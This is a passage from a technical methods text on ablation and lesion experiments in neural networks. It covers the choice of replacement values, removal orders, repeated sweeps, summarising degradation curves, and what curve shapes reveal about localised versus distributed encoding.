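Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared methods over whole sweeps, removing attention neurons (single channels of the heads' outputs) at random in steps of 10%. They added a method they call peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value. With half the neurons removed, the models predicted the right token this often:

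| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample (random tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1% | 44.5% | 42.4% | 41.8% | 27.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 26.1% |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 24.8% |

The three constants gave similar results because most attention neurons have activations clustered symmetrically around zero, so zero, the mean and the peak are nearly equal. The minority that don't probably account for much of the remaining gap. Resampling did far more harm, but its replacement values came from strings of random tokens, and activations from ordinary text might have done less. The ranking also changed as more neurons were removed. At 90% removal in RoBERTa, zeroing left 11.2% accuracy, mean ablation 10.5% and peak ablation 6.4%.

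The choice of replacement value matters much more when the experimenter keeps the module and replaces everything else to test whether the module is sufficient. Oskin ran both tests on sets of components that an attribution method had picked out for individual predictions. Removing the set changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. Keeping only the set preserved the prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases. Zeros scored highest in the second test because most of what the model writes at a given position pushes away from the predicted token, and zeroing everything else removes that opposition. This effect is unrelated to the module, so a high score with zeros in this test is weak evidence of sufficiency.

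### When zero does less damage than the mean

Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average, the opposite of what we would expect from the tense example. They compared the two methods by removing growing numbers of feature maps from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, calculating the average separately for each position in the map. Because of this result, they used zeroing in all their other experiments.

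The likely explanation is that these networks use ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so a unit often outputs exactly 0 when its feature is absent. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Zeroing leaves the unit correct on 90% of images, while mean ablation makes it wrong on all of them. The mean still has the smaller average squared error, 9 against 10, and would be the better choice if the later layers were linear. But they aren't, and fixing two hundred such units at their means would make all two hundred features appear weakly present in every image.

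Zeroing should be less disruptive than mean ablation where units are usually at zero and fire occasionally, as in many image networks, and more disruptive where activations cluster around some other value. If a unit has two common values, such as −3 and +3, both zero and the mean fall in the gap between them. A histogram of each unit's activations on ordinary inputs, made before the lesion, shows which case applies. Han and colleagues warn that both zeroing and mean ablation can push activations outside their normal range.

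### Zero as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues put all these replacements on one scale. They use pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let a(x) be the unit's activation on the input being tested and a(x′) its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and the contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Fixing the unit at a value v gives the dose

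λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the unit at its own activation, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's activation. A dose of 0 puts it midway between the two, where it favours neither answer.

Suppose unit A has an activation of 3 on a true statement and −1 on the false version. For the true statement, m = 1 and Δ = −4, so zeroing gives λ = 2(1 − 0)/(−4) = −0.5. Unit B is like the unit in the tense example, with activations of 4.5 on the true statement and 3.5 on the false version. Its m is 4 and its Δ is −1, so zeroing gives λ = 2(4 − 0)/(−1) = −8. On a true statement, the lesion puts unit B eight times as far from the midpoint as the false version would.

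For the false statement, Δ changes sign, and the doses become +0.5 and +8. Zeroing unit B therefore exaggerates its "false" signal on false statements and reverses its "true" signal on true ones. The unit's output no longer distinguishes the two, and it also pushes the network strongly towards answering "false". Performance might even improve on a test set made up mostly of false statements.

The average dose under mean ablation is zero if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but individual pairs can receive large doses because the formula divides by the contrast. If unit B has activations of 4.3 and 4.1 on some pair, then m = 4.2 and Δ = −0.2, and fixing the unit at 4 gives a dose of −2. In the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of similar statements gives a dose of roughly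 +1 or −1 with equal probability, so half the runs leave the unit almost unchanged and the other half reverse it.

The scale requires matched pairs with opposite answers. Ahmad and colleagues tested it mainly on judging statements true or false, and also on the two-name sentences in GPT-2 small. Most downstream units responded roughly in proportion to the dose between −1 and +1, but in the true-or-false task the response leveled off beyond −1. An experimenter with suitable pairs can compute a unit's dose in a few lines of code before zeroing it. A dose far outside −1 to +1 is a reason to use another replacement value.

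### Deleting and overwriting weights

Some researchers lesion a network by changing its weights. Setting all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as zeroing its activation, since later units receive nothing from it either way. Setting its incoming weights and bias to zero makes the unit output φ(0), where φ is its activation function, so this matches zeroing the activation only when φ(0) is 0. That is true of the activation functions in most current language models, but the older sigmoid function gives 0.5, so a sigmoid unit would keep sending a constant signal. If the experimenter zeroes only the incoming weights, the unit outputs φ(bias).

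For most experiments, changing activations is simpler than deleting weights. The experimenter adds a hook, a short piece of code that intercepts the activation while the model runs, and can remove it afterwards, leaving the model unchanged. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that hooks slow the model slightly, whereas deletion makes it smaller and usually faster. Deleting weights is the natural choice for testing a claim about weights, such as the claim that a particular connection is necessary.

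Zero is less arbitrary for a weight than for an activation, because the positive and negative weights in a large matrix tend to average close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares setting damaged weights to zero with setting them to the average of the whole matrix. The typical change in the model's output, measured by KL divergence, differed by only about 2% between the two. The typical difference was about 17% with row averages and 55% with column averages.

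Overwriting weights with random values removes the learned connection, as zeroing does, but also adds noise. In the tone network, zeroing one of the ten units leaves accuracy at 90%. If a random overwrite instead changes that unit's outgoing weight from +1 to −1, the unit counts against the right answer 70% of the time, and accuracy falls to about 85%. The damage depends on the size of the random values and on the particular draw, so the experimenter has to report the distribution and repeat the lesion many times. Random overwriting also doesn't reliably delete information, because a unit with random incoming weights still responds differently to different inputs, and later layers may be able to use some of those differences. Zeroing the weights is easier to interpret when the claim is that a unit is necessary.

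### Rescaling the surviving units

Silencing a fraction f of a module's units usually shrinks the module's total output to the next layer. Multiplying the remaining units' activations by 1/(1 − f) compensates for this on average. The idea comes from dropout, a training method that silences a random share of units at each step and normally scales up the rest in this way.

If ten independent units each have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a unit that adds them up has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 1.6. Silencing three of the ten lowers the mean of the sum to 28, a drop of more than seven standard deviations. Dividing the remaining seven by 0.7 restores the mean to 40 but also magnifies their deviations, so the sum has a standard deviation of 1.9. Mean ablation, which replaces each of the three units with its mean, also restores the sum's mean but leaves the other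 seven unchanged, giving a standard deviation of 1.3.

Rescaling also assumes that the silenced units resemble the remaining units. If the three silenced units average 1 and the other seven average 5, the intact total is 38, but the rescaled total is 35/0.7 = 50. Such mismatches are likely when the experimenter removes units in ranked order. The scaling factor reaches 10 at f = 0.9 and is undefined at f = 1, where the experiment tests whether the module is necessary. Rescaling would make no difference in the tone network, because the answer depends only on the sign of the total.

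The main curve should leave the surviving units unscaled, because rescaling changes units that the lesion was meant to spare. A second, rescaled curve is informative if the network was trained with dropout on the same units. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with 10, 20 or 30% dropout lost very little training accuracy until the lesion exceeded that fraction. If training also scaled up the surviving units, the rescaled lesion is closer to the training conditions. A large gap between the two curves means that much of the damage came from the smaller total input to the next layer, which is weaker evidence that the silenced units are necessary.

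### Which replacement for which claim

| Claim | Replacement | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| The network needs this component, including its constant output | Zero | Damage may come from the shift alone |
| The network needs what the module computes from its input | Mean, or the most common value if units rarely take the mean | The reference set must vary in the relevant property |
| The network needs the module to tell singular from plural | Value from a matched input of the opposite kind | Everything the two inputs share stays in place |
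| Even the mildest removal of the module's information does damage | Optimal constant | Fit it on separate data |
| The module is sufficient on its own | Mean or resampled values for everything else | Zeros can also remove opposing signals |

For a degradation curve, zero is a reasonable default if the histograms show that most of the module's units are usually at or near zero. Otherwise the mean is better. Running both at f = 1 is worthwhile in either case, because the second run takes little compute. If both lower performance by more than the tolerance, the claim that the module is necessary doesn't depend on the constant part of its activations. If only zeroing does, the network may need the module's usual level of output without using anything the module computes about the input, so the experimenter should narrow the claim.

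The experimenter should use the same kind of replacement along the whole curve and take any means from the intact network. If the replacements are random, reusing the same draws across conditions also helps. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, drew one replacement per attention head and kept it fixed when comparing the intact network with a lesioned one, so that differences between random draws would not be mistaken for an effect of the lesion.

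## Running the sweep: removal order, repeats and summary of the curve

After choosing the units, the measure and the replacement value, the experimenter can silence growing fractions of the module and record the scores. One run is rarely enough, because the curve depends on the order in which the units are silenced.

### The procedure

For a module of n units:

1. Fix a grid of lesion fractions from 0 to 1, and a set of test inputs that played no part in choosing the units.
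2. Score the intact network on those inputs to get Q(0).
3. Put the n units in a random order.
4. For each fraction f on the grid, silence the first f × n units in that order (rounded to a whole number), score the network on the same inputs, and restore the units.
5. Go back to step 3 and draw a new order, until there are R runs.
6. Plot each run as a thin line and the mean of the runs as a thick one.

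If the replacement value is constant, each end of the curve needs to be scored only once, because every removal order silences no units at f = 0 and all of them at f = 1. A grid in steps of 0.1 with 20 orders therefore takes 9 × 20 + 2 = 182 passes through the test set. Using the same inputs in every pass keeps differences in input difficulty from affecting the curve.

The thin lines matter because the mean curve may not resemble any single run. In the tone network where only unit 7 contributes, each run's accuracy stays at 90% until unit 7 is silenced, then drops to 50% and stays there. When a fraction f of units has been silenced in random order, unit 7 is among them with probability f, so the mean accuracy is (90 − 40f)%. At f = 0.5 the mean is 70%, although every run scores either 90% or 50%.

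Silencing units in steps of 10% suits a small module, but in a large one most of the damage can happen within the first step. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) silenced the 5,120 attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B while it completed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. They began with the heads that had the largest estimated effect on the answer. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to below 25%, the chance level for four options, with 125 heads silenced (2.4% of the total). Steps of 10% would have jumped from 0 to 512 heads and missed most of the decline, but their grid was roughly logarithmic (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 32, 50, 80, 125, up to 5,120). They also used the last point to check their code, because every removal order must give the same score once all the heads are silent.

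### Random and ranked orders

Silencing units in random order measures the damage from losing a typical set of a given size. If the units are instead ranked by a score, the sweep can test whether that score predicts which units the network relies on. It does if silencing the highest-scoring units first does more damage than a random order, and silencing the lowest-scoring units first does less. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) compares all three orders for attention heads on school mathematics problems, averaging the random curve over several draws.

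A ranked curve can also lie above the random one. Pinier and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their attention followed a "novelty" profile, which favours the one symbol that appears only once. Silencing the top 800 heads on this list left Llama-3.1-70B with a score of 63.5%, whereas silencing 800 random heads gave a median score below 50%. The novelty heads therefore matter less than average for this task.

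Silencing the most important units first shows how many must be lost to destroy the ability, and silencing the least important first shows how many are enough to sustain it. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ran both sweeps on networks trained on CIFAR-10, ranking units by how much their outputs reveal about the class of an image. In the third hidden layer, silencing the top 70 or so units destroyed the ability, and silencing all the others had almost no effect. In the fourth, which had 500 units, the ability was lost only after about 250 of the top-ranked ones were silenced, yet 100 of those were enough for full accuracy. A sweep from the top alone would have suggested that this layer needs far more units than it does.

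Ranking units from several layers in one list can be misleading. In two-layer networks trained on handwritten digits with dropout, Amjad and colleagues found that silencing the least informative units first did much more damage than silencing units in random order. First-layer units had lower scores than nearly all second-layer units, so the sweep silenced the first layer before it reached the second, which left the second layer without input. When they ranked each layer separately, the more informative units were generally more important, at least in networks with ReLU units. Amjad and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains why Morcos and colleagues found selective units to be no more important than others. It can't be the whole explanation, because that result also held within single layers.

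A fixed ranking also doesn't account for how each removal changes the importance of the remaining units. If two units carry the same information, neither looks important until the other is removed. A greedy order accounts for this by testing every remaining unit at each step and removing the one whose removal does the most damage. When Zhou and colleagues did this for single classes in their place-recognition network, accuracy on the class fell by about 28% after five units and by more than 40% after ten, while removing random sets of the same size made almost no difference. The method takes a lot of computation, with 2,515 evaluations for ten steps over 256 units. It also needs separate data for the final scores, because it picks the units whose removal happens to do the most damage on the images used for the search.

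Some experimenters stop as soon as performance collapses. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a search that silences the top-ranked neurons of a language model in equal steps until the damage passes a threshold. The result is the smallest set of neurons, taken in order from the top of that ranking, that causes a collapse. A different ranking might give a smaller set.

The beginning of a ranked curve is usually more trustworthy than the rest, because the order further down the list is partly noise. Pinier and colleagues compared their fast estimate of each head's effect with a direct measurement in Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads and 91% of the top 150, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60.

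### Nested sets or fresh masks

The procedure above uses nested sets, so the units silenced at f = 0.2 stay silent at f = 0.4, and more are silenced with them. The alternative is to draw a fresh random mask at each fraction. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* does this with weights, setting each weight in the chosen matrix to zero with a probability of 25, 50 or 75% and using a separate mask for each severity.

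Over many draws, the two designs give practically the same mean curve, but their single runs differ. In a nested run of the second tone network, accuracy drops once, when unit 7 is silenced. With fresh masks, unit 7 might be silent at f = 0.4 and working again at f = 0.6, so accuracy would fall from 90% to 50% and then recover. Nested sets are better for following a decline, because the change between two neighbouring points comes only from the units newly silenced between them.

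The drawback of a nested run is that its points depend on one another. If an important unit is removed early, every later point is lower. Fitting a curve as if the points were independent will therefore overstate the precision of the fit. Fresh masks avoid this, but if each unit is silenced independently with a fixed probability, the size of the lesion varies too. With ten units and a probability of 0.5, about a third of masks silence fewer than four units or more than six. In a matrix of a million weights, this variation is negligible.

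Drawing repeatedly from the full set of units causes a different error, because later draws can pick units that are already silent. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) drew this way when they repeatedly silenced a random 25% of the filters in one layer of an image classifier, retraining the classifier each time. Two such draws silence 1 − 0.75² = 44% of the filters on average, rather than 50%, so the horizontal axis has to show the share actually silenced.

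### The area under the curve

To compare many curves, researchers often reduce each to one number, the area beneath it. The scores first need a common scale, on which 1 is the intact network and 0 is the floor:

q(f) = (Q(f) − floor) / (Q(0) − floor)

The floor here is the chance score. Using Q(1) in its place would force every curve down to 0, including that of a module whose complete loss costs only two points. The trapezoidal rule then joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area below them:

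area = sum of (f₂ − f₁) × (q₁ + q₂)/2 over all neighbouring pairs of points

An area of 1 means that the lesions did no damage at any fraction. The invented figures for the two tone networks, with the units silenced in numerical order, show how it works:

| Lesion fraction f | Accuracy, ten units contributing | q | Accuracy, only unit 7 contributing | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 90% | 1 |
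| 0.2 | 87% | 0.93 | 90% | 1 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 0.85 | 90% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 0.70 | 90% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

With equal steps, the trapezoidal rule adds the q values, counting the first and last at half weight, and multiplies the sum by the step. The area is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.93 + 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0) ≈ 0.70 for the first network and 0.2 × (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0.70 for the second. Both areas round to 0.70 even though the first curve declines gradually and the second drops abruptly, so the area can't replace the plot.

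The area also depends on the removal order and the grid. The second network's area would be 0.1 if the experimenter silenced unit 7 first and 0.9 if unit 7 were silenced last. The mean curve over many random orders has an area of 0.5. On a grid in tenths, the two areas from the table would no longer be equal. The first network's would be about 0.75, because every other removal leaves its accuracy unchanged, and the second's would be 0.65, because unit 7 is silenced at f = 0.7. Areas are therefore comparable only between sweeps that use the same kind of order and the same grid.

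Published studies measure different areas. Pinier and colleagues averaged the gap between the ranked and random curves over the first 30% of heads, where the curves are furthest apart. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find the parts of a model responsible for a task, plots performance against the size of the part kept and computes the area under the curve with the trapezoidal rule. It also computes the area between the curve and 1, the level of the full model.

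### The cumulative ablation curves of 2018

Morcos and colleagues ran the best-known sweeps of this kind to test whether networks that memorise their training data depend more on single units than networks that learn general patterns. They used a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. In some training sets they shuffled a share of the labels, so that the network could get those images right only by memorising them. They then zeroed growing numbers of units in ten random orders, drawing from all the hidden units in the digit network and from the feature maps of the last three layers in the other two.

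The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy at smaller lesion fractions than those trained on true labels, although the curves were not always ordered by the share of labels shuffled. Adding random noise to the units instead of silencing them gave the same result. Morcos and colleagues had expected this because memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter. They had to use training accuracy as the score, since a network can't learn anything from shuffled labels that would help with new images.

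To check that the shuffling was not responsible, they trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate. The five networks that did best on new images withstood lesions better than the five that did worst. Across all 200, networks with a larger normalised area tended to generalise better, though they fell into separate clusters instead of following one smooth trend.

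This suggested that the area might help in choosing between networks without a test set. Among 192 more networks, covering 96 combinations of training settings, the rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914. When Morcos and colleagues used the area to pick a combination from a random 48, they found the best one 13% of the time and one of the best five 83% of the time. On average, their choice was about 1 percentage point less accurate than the best available.

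Training with dropout protected networks against the removal of units up to the dropout fraction, whether they were trained on true or shuffled labels. Beyond that fraction, the performance of networks trained on shuffled labels soon began to fall, while those trained on true labels held up much better. The proposed explanation is that a memorising network can store just enough copies of each piece of information to withstand the dropout fraction used in training. A flat start to a curve may therefore reflect that fraction. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, made networks more robust over the whole curve.

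Later researchers have used the area and the curve mostly as measures of generalisation. *AL2* (2020) reports that a penalty on activations during training enlarged the area even at a stage when it made little difference to accuracy. The larger area could be an early sign of better generalisation, or just a direct effect of the penalty on the activations that the lesion removes. *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) sweeps a layer twice, once removing the most active units first and once the least active first, and uses both curves to estimate how well the network will do on new data.

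Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 53. It memorised the training examples long before it could solve new ones. At several points in training, they measured test accuracy at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, with fresh random masks. After 500 passes through the training data, the curve was flat because test accuracy was near zero at every rate. After about 1,000 passes, the network had begun to solve new examples, but even a little dropout hurt it. After about 1,500 passes, rates below 0.2 had almost no effect, and accuracy fell substantially only from a rate of about 0.5. This agrees with the 2018 result, though it comes from a single small network.

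### How much results vary with the draw

Two random lesions of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. In a small digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer, Meyes and colleagues found that silencing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while silencing another lowered it by 1.4. Larger lesions also varied in their effects. When they silenced different groups of filters, each making up 25% of the same layer in a 19-layer image classifier, the resulting accuracies differed by up to 30 points. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that silencing five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8, so a single run could easily have shown no damage or twice as much.

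Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, measured this variation for three kinds of lesion. They damaged a random share of the units in one layer of LLaVA 1.6, a model that processes images and text, and asked it to name pictures. They compared its answers with those of people who had aphasia after a stroke. The answers fell into seven categories, such as correct, related in meaning, or not a real word. A lesion matched a patient if, in at least six categories, the model's number of answers was close enough to the patient's.

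In a pilot with 81 patients, Yang and colleagues counted the patients matched by at least one lesion, and repeated the count with different random choices of units. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of these counts divided by their mean.

| Lesion | Number of draws | Coefficient of variation | Patients matched, lowest to highest draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the weights | 10 | 5.3% | 74–81 |
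| Weights removed | 6 | 9.5% | 60–76 |
| Weights set to zero | 9 | 23.6% | 48–81 |

Zeroing was therefore much less repeatable than noise, probably because noise leaves every unit partly working, so the choice of units matters less. The gap between removing weights and zeroing them is harder to explain, since both silence the units completely, but it may be partly chance. If the counts were normally distributed, the 95% intervals for the coefficient would overlap, running from about 6 to 23% with six draws and from about 16 to 45% with nine. The figures also describe the number of patients matched after a search over many lesions for each patient. The model's accuracy after a single lesion could vary more or less than that.

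For noise, the coefficient fell to between 1.0 and 1.5% in the main experiment, which used 50 draws and 278 patients. More draws give a more precise estimate of the spread but don't shrink it, so the larger group of patients probably explains much of the drop.

The main experiment also shows how much picking the best draw can improve a result. For each patient, Yang and colleagues chose the layer, share of units and noise level that gave the closest match. With the best of the 50 draws at those settings, the model matched 97.8% of patients, but with the median draw it matched 55.8%. The best-draw result shows that a matching lesion exists for nearly every patient, but the median result is a better guide to what the settings usually do. A degradation curve should likewise show the mean or median run.

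Variation between random draws can also make it harder to compare modules. *Artificial Aphasias* checked a subset of lesions and found a distance of 0.173 between the symptoms caused by damaging an attention matrix and those caused by damaging feed-forward matrices. The distance between different random masks was nearly as large, at 0.135. Complete lesions avoid this problem because they silence every unit, leaving no random selection to vary.

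### Choosing the number of draws and the error bars

If s is the standard deviation between runs at some fraction, the standard error of the mean over R runs is s/√R. For a 95% interval of ±E, the experimenter needs about

R = (1.96 × s / E)²

With s = 6 points and a target of ±3 points, R is 15.4, so 16 runs are enough. The value of s should come from where the runs differ most, often the steepest part of the curve. In the tone network that depends on unit 7, s reaches 20 points at f = 0.5, and the same target would take 171 runs. A narrower interval would help little there, because every run is at either 90% or 50%.

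A pilot of ten runs gives a first estimate of s, but the true value could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times that estimate, so it is worth recalculating R as more runs come in. With five runs, the number Pinier and colleagues used for their random curves, the range widens to about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Five runs are enough to reveal a 40-point gap between a ranked and a random curve, but too few to measure the spread.

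The choice of test inputs also adds uncertainty, and running more removal orders doesn't reduce it, because every run uses the same inputs. The resulting standard error is 1.3 points at 80% accuracy on 1,000 test sentences, and 3.5 points at 50% accuracy on the 200 patterns that Pinier and colleagues used. The 40.6% loss that *Compressed Sensing* reports for five zeroed heads had a standard deviation of 6.8 across four random samples of the questions. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's effect varies strongly from one input to the next, and they recommend routinely reporting how stable results are.

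A bootstrap can account for both sources of variation. The experimenter draws R runs and N inputs with replacement from those available, recalculates the mean curve, and repeats this 1,000 times. The error bar at each fraction spans the middle 95% of the recalculated means. Resampling whole runs also accounts for the dependence between nested points. The bootstrap requires saving the score for every input, since inputs can't be resampled from averages alone.

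If the claim is about a type of network, the error bars must also include the variation between separately trained networks. Amjad and colleagues averaged their curves over 35 to 50 networks per setting. Testing ten removal orders in each of five networks gives 50 curves but only five independent networks, so the bootstrap should resample networks first and then removal orders within each network.

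A ranked removal order involves no random draw, but the ranking depends on the data used to compute it. Recomputing the ranking on resampled data and repeating the sweep shows how much the curve depends on the choice of data. The caption should name the source of variation that the error bars cover and state whether they show the standard deviation, which describes how much single lesions differ, or the standard error, which describes how precisely the runs estimate the mean.

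## What the shape of the curve says about localised and distributed encoding

Researchers usually read a gradual decline as a sign of distributed encoding and a sudden collapse as a sign of localised encoding. In *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a network to reconstruct film clips from the activity of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. In one test, using the predicted activity of 116,705 neurons, the reconstructions resembled the right clip more than a wrong one in 92.8% of comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy fell to 89.0% with half the neurons and to 56.8% with a tenth of them. Huang and colleagues took this as support for distributed dependence.

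They may well be right, but other encodings can produce much the same curve. This is easiest to see by calculating the curve for encodings whose layout we know.

### Four toy codes

With each of these codes, the network answers correctly while the code still works and guesses once the code fails. The experimenter silences a fraction f of the units in random order, and the normalised score q(f) is the share of runs in which the code still works.

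If one unit is critical, as in the tone network that depends on unit 7, every single run is a cliff but the mean is a straight line:

q(f) = 1 − f

If k units hold copies of the same information and any one copy is enough, the code fails only when the lesion includes all k. Each copy is silent with probability f, so all of them are silent with probability of about f^k:

q(f) = 1 − f^k

If the network needs all of m units, every one of them has to escape the lesion:

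q(f) ≈ (1 − f)^m

Both powers are approximations that hold when the module is much larger than k or m. In a module of ten units with three required, a lesion of half the module spares all three 8% of the time, while the formula gives 12.5%.

In the last code, many units each add a small amount to a total, and the answer is right while the total stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 2.2 and an item has a total of 10, silencing a fraction f of the units leaves about 10 × (1 − f), so the item fails at f = 1 − 2.2/10 = 0.78. An item with a total of 4 fails at f = 0.45. If a test set contains many items with totals spread evenly between 2.2 and 10, the share still answered correctly is (10 − 2.2/(1 − f))/7.8, which reaches zero at f = 0.78 and stays there.

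| Lesion fraction f | One critical unit | Three copies, any one enough | Three units, all required | Summed, one item with a total of 10 | Summed, many items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 99% | 51% | 100% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 94% | 22% | 100% | 81% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 78% | 6% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 49% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

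In these columns, the most localised code has the straightest decline, while performance for the most distributed code, tested on a single item, drops abruptly. This is the reverse of the usual interpretation.

Two very different codes can have exactly the same mean curve, so more items or more runs would not solve the problem. Suppose the items in the summed code have unequal totals, with a share of 2.2/s having a total of at least s, so that half have at least 4.4 and a tenth have at least 22. The items still right at lesion fraction f are those whose original total was at least 2.2/(1 − f). Their share is 1 − f, which is the same line as for one critical unit.

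The curve that Huang and colleagues measured is also close to the one for three copies. That code would give 87.5% accuracy with half the neurons and 61.6% with a tenth, and the measured values were 89.0% and 56.8%. Three copies among 116,705 neurons is hard to believe, but the curve alone can't rule it out. Huang and colleagues also had evidence from the 11 separate recordings that the neurons came from. Removing any one of the ten recordings they tested changed accuracy by less than a point, so none of those ten contained an indispensable neuron.

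### Extra data that tell the codes apart

The most useful extra data are the lesion fractions at which each item's answer becomes wrong in each run. In the codes with one critical unit, several copies or several required units, all items fail together within a run, but the fraction at which they fail varies between runs. In the summed code, each item fails at nearly the same fraction in every run, but that fraction differs between items. With 100 units that each add 0.1, the item with a total of 10 always fails when the 79th unit is silenced. Even if the contributions vary so much that their standard deviation equals their mean, the item fails between f = 0.74 and f = 0.82 in about two thirds of runs.

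A network could also have a separate critical unit for each item, such as one unit per word. Accuracy over the whole test set would then decline smoothly even within one run. But the point at which each word fails would vary widely from run to run, unlike in the summed code.

If the experimenter saved only the accuracy of each run, the spread between runs is the next best evidence. When every run either survives or fails completely, the standard deviation of q is √(q(1 − q)), or 0.5 when the mean is 0.5. In a large summed code, it is close to zero. Yang and colleagues similarly took the wide spread of their zeroing results as a sign that some sets of units are critical and others redundant.

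Changing the removal order is another way to tell localised from distributed codes. A code that depends on a few units collapses at once if they are removed first and survives to the end if they are removed last, while the order hardly matters for a code that sums similar contributions from its units. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) compared two removal orders in language models specialised for one task. Starting with the neurons most selective for the task brought the models close to failure at 5% removed and to complete collapse near 10%. Starting with neurons associated with other material produced a gradual decline, with no breakdown even at 35%. An experimenter who ran only one of these sweeps could have called the encoding localised or distributed, depending on which one they ran. The collapsed models also produced incoherent text, so some of the neurons ranked as task-selective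 may serve language in general more than the task.

Silencing units one at a time can reveal a single critical unit, or each of several required ones. It reveals nothing when units have copies, and usually nothing when their contributions are summed. Distinguishing these last two cases requires silencing units in combination. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this for six neurons that together lead a language model to write "an" before a vowel. The researchers silenced the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers, apart from some that are always active, and tested all 64 subsets of the six. One neuron kept the KL divergence below 0.5 when paired with any of four of the other five, so the neurons partly substitute for one another. By contrast, removing one neuron from a group that copies words from earlier in the text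 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Why large networks degrade gracefully

The summed code with its threshold of 2.2 comes from Bullinaria's explanation of graceful degradation. The output units in these networks squash their totals into values between 0 and 1. Bullinaria counts an output as correct if it is above 0.9 when it should be 1, or below 0.1 when it should be 0. This requires a total above 2.2 in the first case and below −2.2 in the second.

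Each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) contributes its activation times its connection weight. Dividing this contribution by the total gives the contribution ratio:

C = (weight × activation) / total

If every ratio is far below 1, losing one unit barely changes the total, so it takes many losses to cause an error. A ratio can be above 1 because some contributions are negative. With contributions of +6, −5 and +2, the total is 3 and the first unit has a ratio of 2. Silencing that unit changes the total to −3 and reverses the answer.

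Bullinaria compared 10,000 contribution ratios in a network with 30 hidden units and in one with 100, both trained on the same mixture of items that follow a consistent rule and items that do not. With 100 hidden units, very few ratios were above 1. With 30, many contributions were much larger than the total they fed into, so removing a single one could change the output drastically. Bullinaria concluded that avoiding such effects takes tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. A smooth curve therefore partly reflects spare capacity, and a jagged curve from a small module is weak evidence that its units are specialised.

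Silencing a random fraction f of the units in a large network leaves the average contribution of the remaining units about the same, so the total shrinks in proportion to the number of units left. Multiplying all the weights by 1 − f has the same effect. Items whose totals were only just past the threshold fail first, and training determines which items those are. In a network learning to read aloud, practice on "dint" also improves "tint", because both need the same weight changes for "-int", while practice on "pint" makes "tint" worse. Weight changes from regular items add up, while those from irregular items partly cancel. Frequent items also produce their weight changes more often. The network therefore learns regular and frequent items first, and by the end of training their totals are furthest past the threshold.

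As a result, the items learned first tend to be the last lost. Bullinaria found this pattern after removing hidden units, removing connections and scaling down all the weights. Adding noise to the weights shifts the totals up or down at random instead of shrinking them, but the items nearest the threshold still tend to cross it first. Frequency and regularity can also have opposite effects, so the curves for two kinds of item sometimes cross.

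The mean curve therefore depends partly on the test set. Replacing easy items with hard ones makes accuracy fall earlier, even if the encoding is unchanged. Longer training can make it fall later, because the totals in Bullinaria's network kept growing unless training penalised large weights. Morcos and colleagues found that dropout during training can also produce a flat start to the curve.

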